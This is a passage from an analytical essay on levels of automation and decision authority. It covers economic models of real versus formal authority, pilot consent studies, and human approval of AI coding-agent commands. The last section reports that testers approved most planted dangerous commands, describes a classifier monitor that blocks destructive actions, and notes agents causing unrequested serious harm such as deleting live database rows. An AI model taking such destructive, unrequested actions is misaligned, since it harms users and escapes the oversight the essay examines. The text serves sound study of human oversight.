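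The line between analysis and decision selection is less clear than this example suggests, because analysis often ends in an alarm. Save classifies conflict alerts as information analysis, but whoever sets the alert threshold has to trade missed conflicts against false alarms. The controller makes that trade-off if the screen shows a 20% chance of conflict, but the designer has already made it if the screen shows only an alert that appears at 15%.

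### How one stage limits another

The levels of the four stages can't vary independently. From level 7 upward, the computer carries out its own choice, so a high level of decision selection requires a high level of action implementation. The National Research Council panel noted that a controller can choose whether to speak an instruction or send it by computer only at the lower levels, where the computer offers or suggests options.

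Automating an action does not require automating the decision behind it. In the one-key handoff, the action is highly automated, but the controller alone makes the decision. Analysis and decision selection are also partly independent. For example, a physician can enter her own diagnosis and ask the software only for a treatment.

In this model, a machine can carry out an action that a person has chosen, but it can't fully take over the decision unless it also carries out the action. This restriction comes from the ten levels, which have the computer carrying out the action from level 5 upward. Real workplaces don't always fit it. For example, warehouse software might tell a worker which item to fetch next, and the worker has to obey. The software makes the decision, but the ten levels would put this at level 4, because the computer proposes one action and a person performs it. The 1998 report's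 definition would handle the case better, because it measures automation of decision selection by how far the system constrains the operator's choices, and this worker has no choice.

A shift in authority can also appear under the wrong stage. When a collision avoidance system tells pilots to climb or descend, they normally disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre themselves. Airbus developed a version in which the autopilot, if already on, flies the manoeuvre while the pilots monitor it and can disconnect it at any time. In both versions, Save rates decision selection at the fourth of his six levels. He rates only action implementation differently, at the second of eight levels when the pilots fly the manoeuvre and the sixth when the autopilot does.

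This is a reasonable description of the work, because the system computes the same manoeuvre either way. But the older version relies on the pilots to act, whereas the newer one makes the aircraft climb or descend unless they intervene. That difference resembles the step from approval to veto, where Inagaki placed the boundary, but it appears in the SESAR taxonomy only as a change in who carries out the action. Save rightly rejects the claim that the newer version takes pilots out of the loop, since they still have to watch the manoeuvre and talk to air traffic control, though their right to decide what the aircraft does is weaker.

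The older version shows how much these ratings depend on the definition of a decision. Inagaki counted its advice as a suggestion, whereas Save calls it "low-level automatic decision making". Both descriptions are defensible because the pilots have little freedom to refuse the advice.

### Steering a choice that a person still makes

Automation can narrow a person's choice without taking it away. Save describes two versions of a tool that helps controllers space out arriving aircraft. One showed only that an aircraft should gain two minutes or more, or lose six minutes or more. The other gave an exact speed and time to begin the descent. In principle the exact version would have produced a more orderly sequence, but the controllers who tested it had to work around difficult terrain and other local constraints, and they preferred the first version. It let them choose whether to delay an aircraft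 by slowing it down or by starting its descent early. With the exact version, a controller who wanted to do something slightly different had to ignore the tool.

Filtering can steer a choice even earlier. Suppose two aircraft are converging, and the controller could either have one climb or turn the other through airspace that the military has just released. The display leaves out that airspace because a programmer classed it as irrelevant to civil traffic, so she has one aircraft climb. Under the model, decision selection was not automated at all, because she chose the action and spoke the instruction, but the display rule had already removed one of her two options.

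Highlighting information leaves all of it available to the operator, and so does a filter that lets her call up whatever it has hidden. The National Research Council panel listed six features that raise the level of information automation: filtering data, answering the operator's requests, sending information to the people who need it, transforming data, estimating confidence and checking sensors against one another. Filtering can reduce the operator's control over a decision, and the ability to request hidden data can restore it. A higher level of information automation may therefore mean either more or less human authority, depending on which features the system has.

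Filtering also blurs the boundary between stages. Suppose a company receives 200 applications for a job, and software shows the manager ten of them. If the applications count as information, the software is filtering, which belongs to information acquisition. If the applicants count as options, it is narrowing the options to a few, which is level 3 of decision selection. Both descriptions fit the software, so a vendor who preferred to say that its product made no decisions could choose the first.

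Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledged that the four stages simplify how people think. Stages overlap in time, and people often act, look at the result and think again. Parasuraman's team defended the model as useful in practice, not as a full theory of the mind. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that it is useful enough. They agree with Kaber that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can differ from what researchers observe in real systems.

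The conflict-checking tools that wait for a request show how analysis and decision selection overlap. A controller thinks of an instruction, asks the computer whether it would cause a conflict, and changes it if it would. The computer's analysis comes after the controller has made a provisional choice and may lead her to reverse it. If she drops every instruction that the computer flags, the computer has an effective veto over her decisions, although decision selection would still be at level 1 in the profile.

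## What authority over a decision consists of

Engineers created the ten levels and four stages to describe equipment. Economists have studied authority more directly, because the owners of a large company have to leave most of its decisions to other people. These theories are about people, but they divide authority into parts that also apply to software.

### Four steps in a company's decisions

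Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, asked why large companies survive even though the managers who make the decisions may own little of the company and lose little when a decision goes wrong. They divided the decision process into four steps:

- Initiation: drawing up proposals.
- Ratification: choosing which proposals go ahead.
- Implementation: carrying out those proposals.
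- Monitoring: measuring how well the decision-makers performed and rewarding them accordingly.

Fama and Jensen group initiation and implementation as decision management, and ratification and monitoring as decision control. They argue that organisations whose managers don't bear the consequences of their decisions survive by giving management and control of the same decision to different people. A factory manager might propose a new production line and later build it, while the board approves the plan and judges the results. Auditors follow the same principle when they recommend that different people send bills and record customers' payments. The owner of a small firm can safely do all four steps herself, because she has the relevant knowledge and bears the losses from her own mistakes.

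Software doesn't bear the consequences of its mistakes, so the same reasoning suggests that someone else should control any decision it manages. Level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale fits this pattern, because the computer proposes an action and carries it out only after a person ratifies it. At level 7 the person can still monitor the computer but no longer ratifies its actions.

The four steps are too coarse in places to describe authority. Ratification includes both picking one of five proposals and approving the only one submitted, though whoever submits a single proposal has already made most of the choice. Monitoring includes judging a decision but not necessarily undoing it. No step sets the objective, because Fama and Jensen assume that most people's contracts already commit them to serving the owners.

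Fama and Jensen say more about who can remove a decision-maker. A company's board can hire and fire the top managers and set their pay. Shareholders generally keep a vote on who sits on the board, who audits the accounts, and whether to merge or issue new stock. Mutual fund investors have a more direct remedy, because each can cash in her share on demand without persuading anyone else, and every withdrawal takes assets out of the managers' control. Fama and Jensen describe this as a partial takeover or liquidation.

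### Six decision rights

Dividing these steps further and adding the objective gives six rights. The table applies them to the bank branch where the loan officer always follows the credit score.

| Right | What its holder can do | Who holds it in the branch |
|---|---|---|
| Set the objective and limits | Say what the decision should achieve and which actions are out of bounds | The credit committee, which set the cut-off at 600 |
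| Propose options | Put actions forward and leave others out | The credit model, in effect |
| Choose | Pick one of the options | The officer, under the bank's rules |
| Approve or veto before execution | Let a chosen action go ahead or stop it | The officer, who signs the letter |
| Review and reverse afterwards | Check an action already taken and undo it | The manager reviews, but only letters that go against the score |
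| Change or withdraw the delegation | Give any of these rights to someone else or take it back | The credit committee, which can stop using the model |

Implementation is not on the list, because carrying out an action that someone else has settled is a task.

The limits on authority matter as much as the objective. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, quote Herbert Simon's definition, in which a worker accepts a boss's authority only within an "area of acceptance". With software, the limits usually restrict whatever receives the authority. For instance, a bank might let a model decide only on loans below €5,000.

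### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. They observe that shareholders have limited control over their board, which top executives may dominate, and that those executives often rubber-stamp the projects their divisions submit.

Their model explains how a supervisor can lose control without giving up any right. A supervisor and a subordinate could carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects all look alike until someone investigates, and some are bad enough that neither person would pick one without knowing more. Each investigates separately and learns either what all the projects are worth or nothing. The supervisor learns their worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e.

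| Who knows what the projects are worth | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor, whether or not the subordinate does | E | She picks her favourite project |
| Only the subordinate | (1 − E)e | He proposes his favourite and she approves it |
| Neither | (1 − E)(1 − e) | Nothing goes ahead |

Suppose the subordinate is a computer system that always has a recommendation, so e = 1. The supervisor has time to work out one case in twenty for herself, so E = 0.05. The system's proposals then settle (1 − 0.05) × 1 = 95% of cases, although officially it only recommends and she can overrule it. If the system had a recommendation in only 60% of cases, it would settle 57% and the supervisor 5%, and nothing would go ahead in the other 38%.

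The supervisor is acting sensibly when she approves proposals she hasn't examined. Suppose her favourite project is worth 100 to her and the system's favourite is worth 90 to her on average. If she approves every proposal she hasn't examined, she can expect 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 90 = 90.5 per case, not counting the time she spends. If she rejects them all, she can expect 5.

As in the loan office, her records would show little of this. Suppose the average is 90 because she and the system rank the same option first in nine cases out of ten, and the system's top option is worth nothing to her in the tenth. In 1,000 cases, she examines 50 and overrules the system in five of them. She approves the other 950 without examining them, including 95 in which she would have chosen differently. Her record shows 995 approvals, the same as that of a supervisor who examined all 1,000 cases and objected to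 only five.

The supervisor's share of the decisions also depends on how good the system is. In the model, she chooses how much to investigate, and she investigates less when the subordinate is better informed or has aims closer to hers. Suppose examining a share E of the cases reduces her expected gain by 100E², and the system has a recommendation in a share e of them. Her expected gain is then 100E + 90(1 − E)e − 100E², which is highest when E = (100 − 90e)/200. If e is 0.5, she examines 27.5% of the cases and the system settles about 36%. If an upgrade raises e to 1, she examines 5% and the system settles 95%, although her formal powers have not changed.

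Overload has the same effect. If she takes on a second system of the same kind, and her effort depends on the total number of cases she examines, she examines only 2.5% of the cases from each. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2017) calls it "real machine authority" when one person's judgment has to cover too many situations. A supervisor who loses money by waiting will also investigate briefly or not at all. Adding supervisors may not help, because each has less reason to investigate when several share the benefit of a good decision. Aghion and Tirole show that the chance that any of them knows the facts can then fall.

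The 95% figure depends on what happens when the supervisor refuses a proposal. In the model, refusing means doing nothing, which is worth zero. If she could fall back on a standard procedure worth 95, she would use it in every case she hadn't examined, and the system would settle none of them. She would also refuse if the system's aims were so far from hers that its proposals did more harm than good on average.

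A supervisor might also demand evidence. Aghion and Tirole describe a variant in which one of the plausible projects would lose her money, and the subordinate can prove that he isn't proposing that one. Even if she knows nothing about the projects, she can withhold approval until she sees the proof. She has to be able to verify it, though, and a system that gives a score without reasons gives her no proof to check.

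Real supervisors usually have partial knowledge. An air traffic controller who hasn't worked out a conflict may still notice that the proposed turn leads into a thunderstorm. This gives her more control than the model allows, at least over the worst proposals.

The model needs another adjustment to apply to software. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate has a career to think about and dislikes some kinds of work, so his favourite project can differ from the supervisor's. With software, the gap between 90 and 100 comes instead from its errors and from the objective its designers gave it. So part of the real authority belongs to the designers, as with the physician's treatment software.

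The right to reverse a decision is weaker than the right to veto it. In what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the subordinate acts without prior approval, and the supervisor can reverse the decision later by stopping the project, at a cost. If stopping it costs her 30, she will reverse a decision that would lose her 100 but tolerate one that would lose her 20. The more expensive a decision is to reverse, the larger the loss she will tolerate.

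Aghion and Tirole concede that real authority is hard to measure. They suggest using questionnaires, looking at who benefits from decisions, counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, and seeing whom others in the organisation court. Counting how often superiors overrule subordinates can mislead, because subordinates may not propose what they expect a superior to reject. Looking at whom people court might work better in the loan office. If brokers who used to phone the officer began asking how the bank calculates the score, they would have worked out that the score determines the outcome of their clients' applications.

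### A person or an AI with the final say

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the model to an employer who can give the final decision to either an employee or an AI. The employee may want something different from the employer, as when a truck driver would like to route a trip through a friend's town for lunch. The AI picks the employer's preferred option whenever it can identify it, but sometimes it can't, perhaps because the relevant information isn't in digital form. The party without the final decision can still recommend an option, which is adopted if the other party hasn't found one.

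When the AI may settle a case anyway, the employee has less reason to work it out and may "fall asleep at the wheel". The table applies one version of their model to invented values. The employer gets 100 from its own favourite option and 80 from the employee's favourite. The employee gets half as much from the employer's favourite as from his own. His effort is the probability that he works out a case.

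| Cases the AI can work out | Employee's effort if the AI decides | Value to the employer | Employee's effort if he decides | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80 | 100% | 80 |
| 50% | 50% | 70 | 75% | 72.5 |
| 90% | 10% | 90.8 | 55% | 84.5 |

This employer is better off with no AI than with one that can work out half the cases, whoever has the final say, because the employee's drop in effort outweighs what the AI contributes. If the employer uses that AI anyway, the employee should have the final say, since he tries harder when the AI can't overrule him. The AI should have the final say if it can work out 90% of the cases.

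These results depend on how strongly people's effort responds to the AI, and Athey and colleagues offer no data on that. Oddly, their model also implies that an employer might deliberately install a less reliable AI to keep the employee alert, or a biased one whose choices the employee dislikes so much that he works harder to avoid them. They call the first "unreliable" AI and the second "antagonistic" AI.

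Besides the employee and the AI, the model includes an employer, who chooses which of them makes the decision. The employer can base this choice on how capable the AI is, and the employer's interests define what counts as a good decision. Someone who looked only at how the employee and the AI divide the work would miss both powers.

### Who may change the division of work

The sixth right is to decide who does which part of the work and to change that division, which Sheridan calls allocation authority. When a co-pilot is flying an airliner, the co-pilot has control, but the captain has allocation authority because the captain can take over at any time. The captain will usually share the responsibility if something goes wrong. The captain has this authority even if the co-pilot is better at landing in a crosswind.

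A sensible rule for designers is to give nobody more authority than they have the ability to use, or more responsibility than authority. Ability here includes time and information as well as skill. An employer would break this rule by blaming the overloaded supervisor for all 95 approvals that she would have decided differently, because she had the right to refuse each one but lacked the time to find out that she should.

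Machines can also have allocation authority. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that a machine sometimes needs to take over without asking. They consider a driver who hasn't braked although the vehicle ahead is slowing sharply. The computer could warn the driver or apply the brakes itself. In both cases it has to recognise the danger and detect that the driver isn't braking, but a warning works only if the driver then reacts.

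Suppose the computer detects the danger with probability 0.95 and the driver's inaction with probability 0.99, and the driver reacts to a warning with probability 0.8. Automatic braking then prevents 0.95 × 0.99 = 94% of these accidents, and the warning prevents 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 75%. Whatever the probabilities, a warning can't prevent more of these accidents than automatic braking.

False alarms are more dangerous with automatic braking than with a warning system, even though both produce them equally often, because the car behind may run into a vehicle that brakes needlessly. The computer could wait until it is more certain, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to react. The comparison is based on a calculation rather than a trial with drivers, and it doesn't quantify the harm from false alarms. It supports giving the machine authority in emergencies that are too short for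 a person to act, provided false alarms are rare enough.

Inagaki and Sheridan also discuss a driver who is about to change lanes without noticing a faster car approaching from behind. With "hard protection", the computer ignores the driver's steering for a while. With "soft protection", the steering wheel becomes stiffer, but the driver can override the computer by using more force. Both systems detect the same danger and resist the same movement, but they differ in whether the computer or the driver has final authority.

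Clamann (2003) tested allocation authority in the laboratory in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*. Forty novices performed a simulated air traffic control task while monitoring a gauge. Their performance on the gauge task was used to measure workload, which determined when control of the main task should shift between the person and the computer. The computer suggested each shift in one trial, leaving the person to accept it or not, and imposed each shift in the other. Each participant had automation at only one of the four stages, except for a control group that had none.

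During automated periods, participants did better on the air traffic task when the computer had suggested the automation than when it had imposed it. Clamann had expected suggestions to hurt performance when the automation handled analysis or decisions, because people would have to consider each suggestion while doing a demanding task. He found no evidence of this, though with 40 people in five groups he could have missed a modest effect.

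Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002), in *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*, used a similar pair of tasks to compare the four stages. People adapted better to automation that switched on and off if it gathered information or carried out actions than if it handled analysis or decisions. They also describe an earlier experiment in which experienced controllers used a tool that detected conflicts and advised how to resolve them. The controllers' mental workload rose less when the tool came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on or always off.

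These experiments measured performance and workload, mostly among people new to the task, so they can't establish who should have allocation authority in a real control room. But Clamann's comparison shows that allocation authority is a separate variable from the stage being automated. He automated the same stage in both of a participant's trials and changed only who made the final decision on switching, and this affected performance.

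### What the two schemes record

The ten levels and the four stages both describe a division between "the human" and "the computer", as if only one person were involved. In practice, several people usually hold the six rights. Suppose a bank has software that proposes loan decisions and sends the letter once the local officer approves. If the bank then moves the right of approval to a manager at head office, the officer loses her authority, but the software stays at level 5 because a human still has to approve.

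The table compares the two schemes on each right. The four-stage model uses the ten levels for decision selection, so it has most of the same gaps.

| Right | Do the ten levels record it? | Do the four stages record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Set the objective and limits | No | No, although selecting an action depends on values that someone has set |
| Propose options | Yes, at levels 2 to 4 | Yes, under decision selection, although filtering at an earlier stage can also remove options |
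| Choose | In part: they show who has the formal right, but not whether the person ever departs from the computer's suggestion | In part, with the same gap |
| Approve or veto before execution | In part: levels 5 and 6 cover a person checking the computer, but no level covers a computer checking a person | In part, with the same gap |
| Review and reverse afterwards | In part: levels 7 to 10 show whether the person learns of the action, but not whether anyone can undo it | In part, with the same gap |
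| Change or withdraw the delegation | No | No: a designer sets the levels, but the profile does not show who can change them later |

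## When a person's approval or veto is a real check

At level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a person has to approve the computer's action, and at level 6 she has a limited time to veto it. The level doesn't show how many proposals she has to judge, what she can see of each one, whether she would notice a fault, or how hard it is for her to say no, though any of these can make her approval or veto worthless.

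### One reviewer and 600 proposals an hour

Suppose a system produces 600 proposals an hour and a reviewer needs 20 seconds to judge one. She can consider 180 an hour, or 30%. At level 6, the other 420 go ahead unreviewed, although she nominally has a veto over all 600.

She could review all 600 proposals by spending six seconds on each, but she would recognise fewer faults. Alternatively, software could select the 180 riskiest-looking proposals for her to review. The table compares these choices, assuming that 40 of the 600 proposals are faulty. She recognises three in four of the faulty proposals she reviews when she spends 20 seconds on each, and one in four when she spends six. The software's selection contains 32 of the 40 faulty proposals.

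| How she works | Proposals she considers | Faulty ones among them | Faulty ones she stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds each, in no special order | 180 | 12 | 9 |
| 6 seconds each | 600 | 40 | 10 |
| 20 seconds each, on the software's selection | 180 | 32 | 24 |

If the reviewer looks at every proposal, she stops only one more faulty proposal than if she reviews 30% of them properly. She stops far more when the software selects which ones she reviews, but then whoever wrote the selection rule decides which 420 proposals she never sees.

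At level 5, the unexamined proposals wait instead of going ahead. After an eight-hour shift, 3,360 of them are in the queue, and few employers would accept that for long. If her manager tells her to clear the queue, she again has six seconds for each proposal, and 30 faulty ones an hour go ahead with her approval, as many as a veto would let through at the same pace.

A longer time limit on the veto helps when proposals arrive in bursts, but not when they keep arriving faster than she can judge them. If 30 proposals arrive at once and nothing follows for ten minutes, a ten-minute limit lets her judge them all, while a one-minute limit lets her judge three. If ten proposals arrive every minute, she can still judge only three a minute, however long each one waits.

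Refusing may also take longer than approving. Suppose approval takes one click, but each refusal requires a report that takes two minutes, and the reviewer refuses one proposal in twenty. Her average time per proposal rises from 20 seconds to 26, so she considers 138 an hour instead of 180. The extra work also gives her a reason to approve doubtful proposals.

### What pilots consent to

Aviation researchers call the level 5 arrangement "management by consent". It became a practical concern once controllers could send clearances (instructions and permissions to fly a certain way) to aircraft as data. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested whether pilots notice when they should refuse consent.

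Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to a series of clearances. Every descent contained a different conflict. In some, the clearance itself was wrong. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), an earlier conference paper, gives the example of an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In others, the clearance was acceptable but the automation carried it out in a way the pilot wouldn't have wanted, doing more than expected, less, or something different.

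The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop actions they had the right to stop. They did particularly badly when the fault lay in how the automation carried out the clearance, and worst when it did more than they expected. Suppose a pilot accepts a new crossing altitude and the computer also deletes a speed limit he entered earlier. If he checks only the altitude before consenting, he approves the instruction without knowing that the aircraft will no longer follow the speed limit.

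Olson and Sarter blame the automation's poor feedback and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next. A pilot with no clear expectation has nothing to compare the display with. In his 1999 dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson adds that pilots detected fewer conflicts if they had high trust in air traffic control or low trust in the automation. The effect of low trust is odd, because one would expect a suspicious pilot to check more carefully, but perhaps suspicion doesn't help much if the pilot doesn't know where to look.

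The pilots were experienced professionals flying a familiar kind of descent. They also met a conflict on every descent, so the experiment may well have made them look more vigilant than they would be at work. In regular service, a pilot might accept hundreds of sound clearances before a bad one.

Better displays may help more with some kinds of automation than with others. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found in two experiments that operators benefited from seeing what the automation was doing when it controlled individual components of a plant. They could not reproduce the benefit in a third experiment, in which the automation took over whole procedures. A person who approves a long sequence of actions is in a position more like that of the operators in the third experiment.

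A person with a veto must also decide when to use it. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied proposals similar to free flight, in which the controller would step in only when something went wrong, known as management by exception. They taught working controllers, pilots and dispatchers the rules of the proposed system before presenting them with it in an experiment. They call the controller's position a dilemma in their subtitle. Early on, the controller has little evidence that two aircraft will come too close, and intervening may delay one of them unnecessarily. If the controller waits for good evidence, there may be too little time left to separate them.

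### Faulty facts and faulty recommendations

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who described it in the 1990s, distinguished errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system didn't alert them. A right of approval can prevent only errors of commission, because if the software fails to propose a necessary action, such as closing a valve, the operator has no proposal to reject.

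Crocoll and Coury (1990), in *Status or Recommendation*, tested whether the harm done by wrong advice depends on the type of advice. Participants had to identify and engage targets in a simulated air-defence task with the help of an imperfect aid, which gave some of them information about the target's status and others a recommendation. Errors in the recommendations did more damage than errors in the status information.

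A plausible reason is that someone who is told only that an aircraft is probably hostile still has to work out what to do, and may notice that its course or speed doesn't fit. If the system recommends firing, she can skip that step. In the four-stage model, status information is part of analysis and a recommendation is part of decision selection. The experiment therefore suggests that a person is a weaker check on decision selection than on analysis, even though she has the same right to disagree in both.

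### Taking over after a failure

Approving proposals all day may also leave a person less able to work without the automation. Kaber and Endsley count both accepting or rejecting a computer's actions and monitoring a process for faults as "out-of-the-loop" work, because the person handles information passively instead of controlling anything. When the automation breaks down, she has to take over a process she has only been watching.

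The experiment with coloured boxes described earlier tested this by making the automation fail. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) seems to report the same experiment more fully. Participants recovered less well from a failure when the automation had carried out the actions without them, even though this kind of automation had helped them most while it worked. This supports the National Research Council panel's advice that controllers should speak their instructions themselves, even when a computer has suggested them.

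Two other results fit less well with the idea that people should stay involved at every step. Performance was significantly worse when the human and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. Participants also had a lower workload and understood the situation better when the computer selected the option, perhaps because they had more time to watch the screen.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a test in which a pilot and a computer shared the work of an attack. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot controlled the weapon's release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, and the paper concludes that performance alone justifies leaving the final release to them. But this result concerns alertness,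 and a pilot who can't check the computer's identification of the target may have little else to go on when deciding whether to release the weapon.

Single experiments of this kind are small and often have conflicting results. The 2014 meta-analysis that Wickens co-wrote combined 18 of them. It ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by how well people did. It then measured the match between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical).

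| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

People with more automation did better while it worked and worse when it broke down. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They found no medium level that gave the benefit without the drawback. The results for situation awareness were less consistent. It fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four, and rose in two, including Endsley and Kaber's.

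They then looked separately at six experiments that compared automated analysis with automated decision selection. The trade-off was much sharper in these, with an average tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They explain that people who choose actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation, just as people remember words they have produced better than words they have only read. They advise that people keep some part in both choosing actions and carrying them out if recovery from failure is a serious concern.

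This is only suggestive support for treating the move to decision selection as special. Judging by the individual results, the −0.90 seems to come from only two of the six experiments, since the others didn't have people take over after a complete breakdown. Tau also compares rankings, so it doesn't show whether an extra level of automation would slow recovery by a second or an hour. And Endsley and Kaber's finding that awareness improved when the computer made the selection is evidence against this view.

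### The dispute over realistic work

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments, Air Force personnel new to the task in one, and experts in only three. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can learn much from such results about a power station or a control centre. They share the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that complex technological systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree. If so, researchers can't predict how operators will perform in a complex system by extrapolating from a simple one, and would do better to draw principles from studying the complex system itself.

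*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) tested the lumberjack effect by having expert operators perform realistic tasks in a simulator that reproduced the whole control room of a nuclear power plant. The study did not find the predicted trade-off, and it concluded that the model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* is a reply by Angelia Sebok and three researchers who worked on the meta-analysis, including Wickens and Onnasch. They accept that the degree of automation had no effect in the simulator but deny that this refutes the model. The experiment was not originally planned as a test of the model. They also question whether its automation, a computerised system for following operating procedures, was the right kind, and whether the experiment measured the right things.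 A test of the model has to vary the amount of automation on some task and then make that same automation fail. If something else fails, operators may cope equally well whatever the level of automation.

The reply is partly fair, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. The null result came from a study designed for another purpose, and the experiments that found the effect gave students simple tasks, so neither is strong evidence about whether it occurs in a nuclear control room. Experts may keep their understanding of a plant because they can draw on years of other knowledge, or nobody may yet have tested them with the kind of failure that would reveal the effect.

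This dispute is mainly about how well people take over after automation has stopped, so it matters less for approval and veto than it might seem. Someone with a veto has to notice when automation that is still running is about to do the wrong thing, and Olson and Sarter's pilots had trouble with that despite their experience.

### Approving an AI agent's commands

AI agents have made approval an everyday task for people outside control rooms. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, writes software by reading files and running commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission before running many commands, which is level 5 automation repeated dozens or hundreds of times a day.

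*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show whether users review the requests carefully, since a perfect reviewer would also approve every harmless command. When the agent presents a plan for the whole job, the same users reject 39%. This may only mean that they find more to dislike in plans, or send them back for small changes. But a plan still gives users better conditions for a decision than the sixtieth request to run a command, because it comes once, before the work starts, is in ordinary language, and concerns what the user wants done.

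To test whether people would refuse a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

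The company was comparing the testers with its "auto mode", in which a separate automated classifier checks each action and blocks those it rates as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The published figures are enough to calculate how the classifier's decisions overlapped with the testers'.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
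|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have raised the share of commands blocked in this experiment only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused just six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have refused about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, so commands that got past the classifier were also more likely to get past the testers.

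One reason to be careful with these numbers is that Anthropic sells the product and published them to justify making auto mode the default on its individual and team plans from August 14, 2026. The testers also worked in a test environment with no project to lose, so they may have been less careful than real developers. The 89% doesn't count harmless commands that the classifier blocks by mistake, so a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Still, a developer with a deadline also has reasons not to read each request, and the fall from 17% to 5% is what we would expect from the older research on long, uneventful watches.

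Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but developers chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A model also graded the sessions.

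Many users had already given up some of their right of approval. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. An earlier Anthropic study, summarised in gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), found that new users let the agent work without asking for approval about 20% of the time, while experienced users did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

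gu-log takes this to mean that experienced users supervise differently, watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. In the terms of the ten levels, they have exchanged a right of approval for the chance to intervene in actions already under way. They might use that chance well. But the interruption rate doesn't show what proportion of harmful actions they caught, and they may simply have been giving the agent longer and harder jobs that needed more correction.

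Auto mode moves the right of approval again, this time to a classifier that Anthropic designed. The classifier approves or blocks each action, and the user decides only if the agent asks or if the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The user can still set limits by adding to the list of forbidden actions, and can withdraw the delegation at any time by returning to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems that run a live service. That advice is consistent with its experiment if such changes are rare enough for the developer to read each one.

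### From missed errors to authority

Almost all of this research measured how well people performed, how much they knew about the situation and how hard they had to work, so drawing conclusions about authority from it requires a further inference.

A tester who approves a dangerous command without reading it has the formal right to stop it but no real control over whether it runs. Where the risk is that errors go unnoticed, the share of planted errors that people catch is therefore a rough measure of how real their authority is. It corresponds to the share of cases that the supervisor in Aghion and Tirole's model works out for herself. An employer who wants to know whether a veto works could plant a few harmless errors each week and count how many are refused.

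Poor performance doesn't always mean a lack of authority, though. One of Olson and Sarter's pilots might have seen the conflict, thought it unimportant and accepted the clearance anyway. He would still have made the decision himself, even if it was a bad one. Another might have accepted the same clearance without seeing the conflict. Both count as failures to intervene, and an experimenter could tell them apart only by asking the pilots what they had noticed.

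Good situation awareness doesn't guarantee authority either. The loan officer in the earlier example knew which six files she disagreed with, but she followed the credit score because departures from it counted against her. The experimenters didn't penalize refusals, so a workplace that does may have a weaker check than their results suggest.

Planted errors also have to be ones that everyone would recognise as errors. They can't test a disagreement about values, like the one between the physician and the designers of the treatment software, because neither side is simply wrong. Testing those disagreements requires the comparison suggested for the loan office, between the reviewer's own view of a file and the outcome. Suppose a reviewer judges 200 files before seeing the software's recommendations and disagrees with it on 30. If the outcome matches her initial view in 24 of the 30, she has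 real influence. If it matches in only three, either the software has persuaded her or something is discouraging her from overruling it, and the employer would have to ask her which.

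## Trading: who makes the investment decision and who executes it

In an investment firm, a person may decide to buy a share and have a computer carry out the purchase, or a computer may do both. European regulators require firms to report the two roles separately, and these official records can be compared with the levels and stages of automation.

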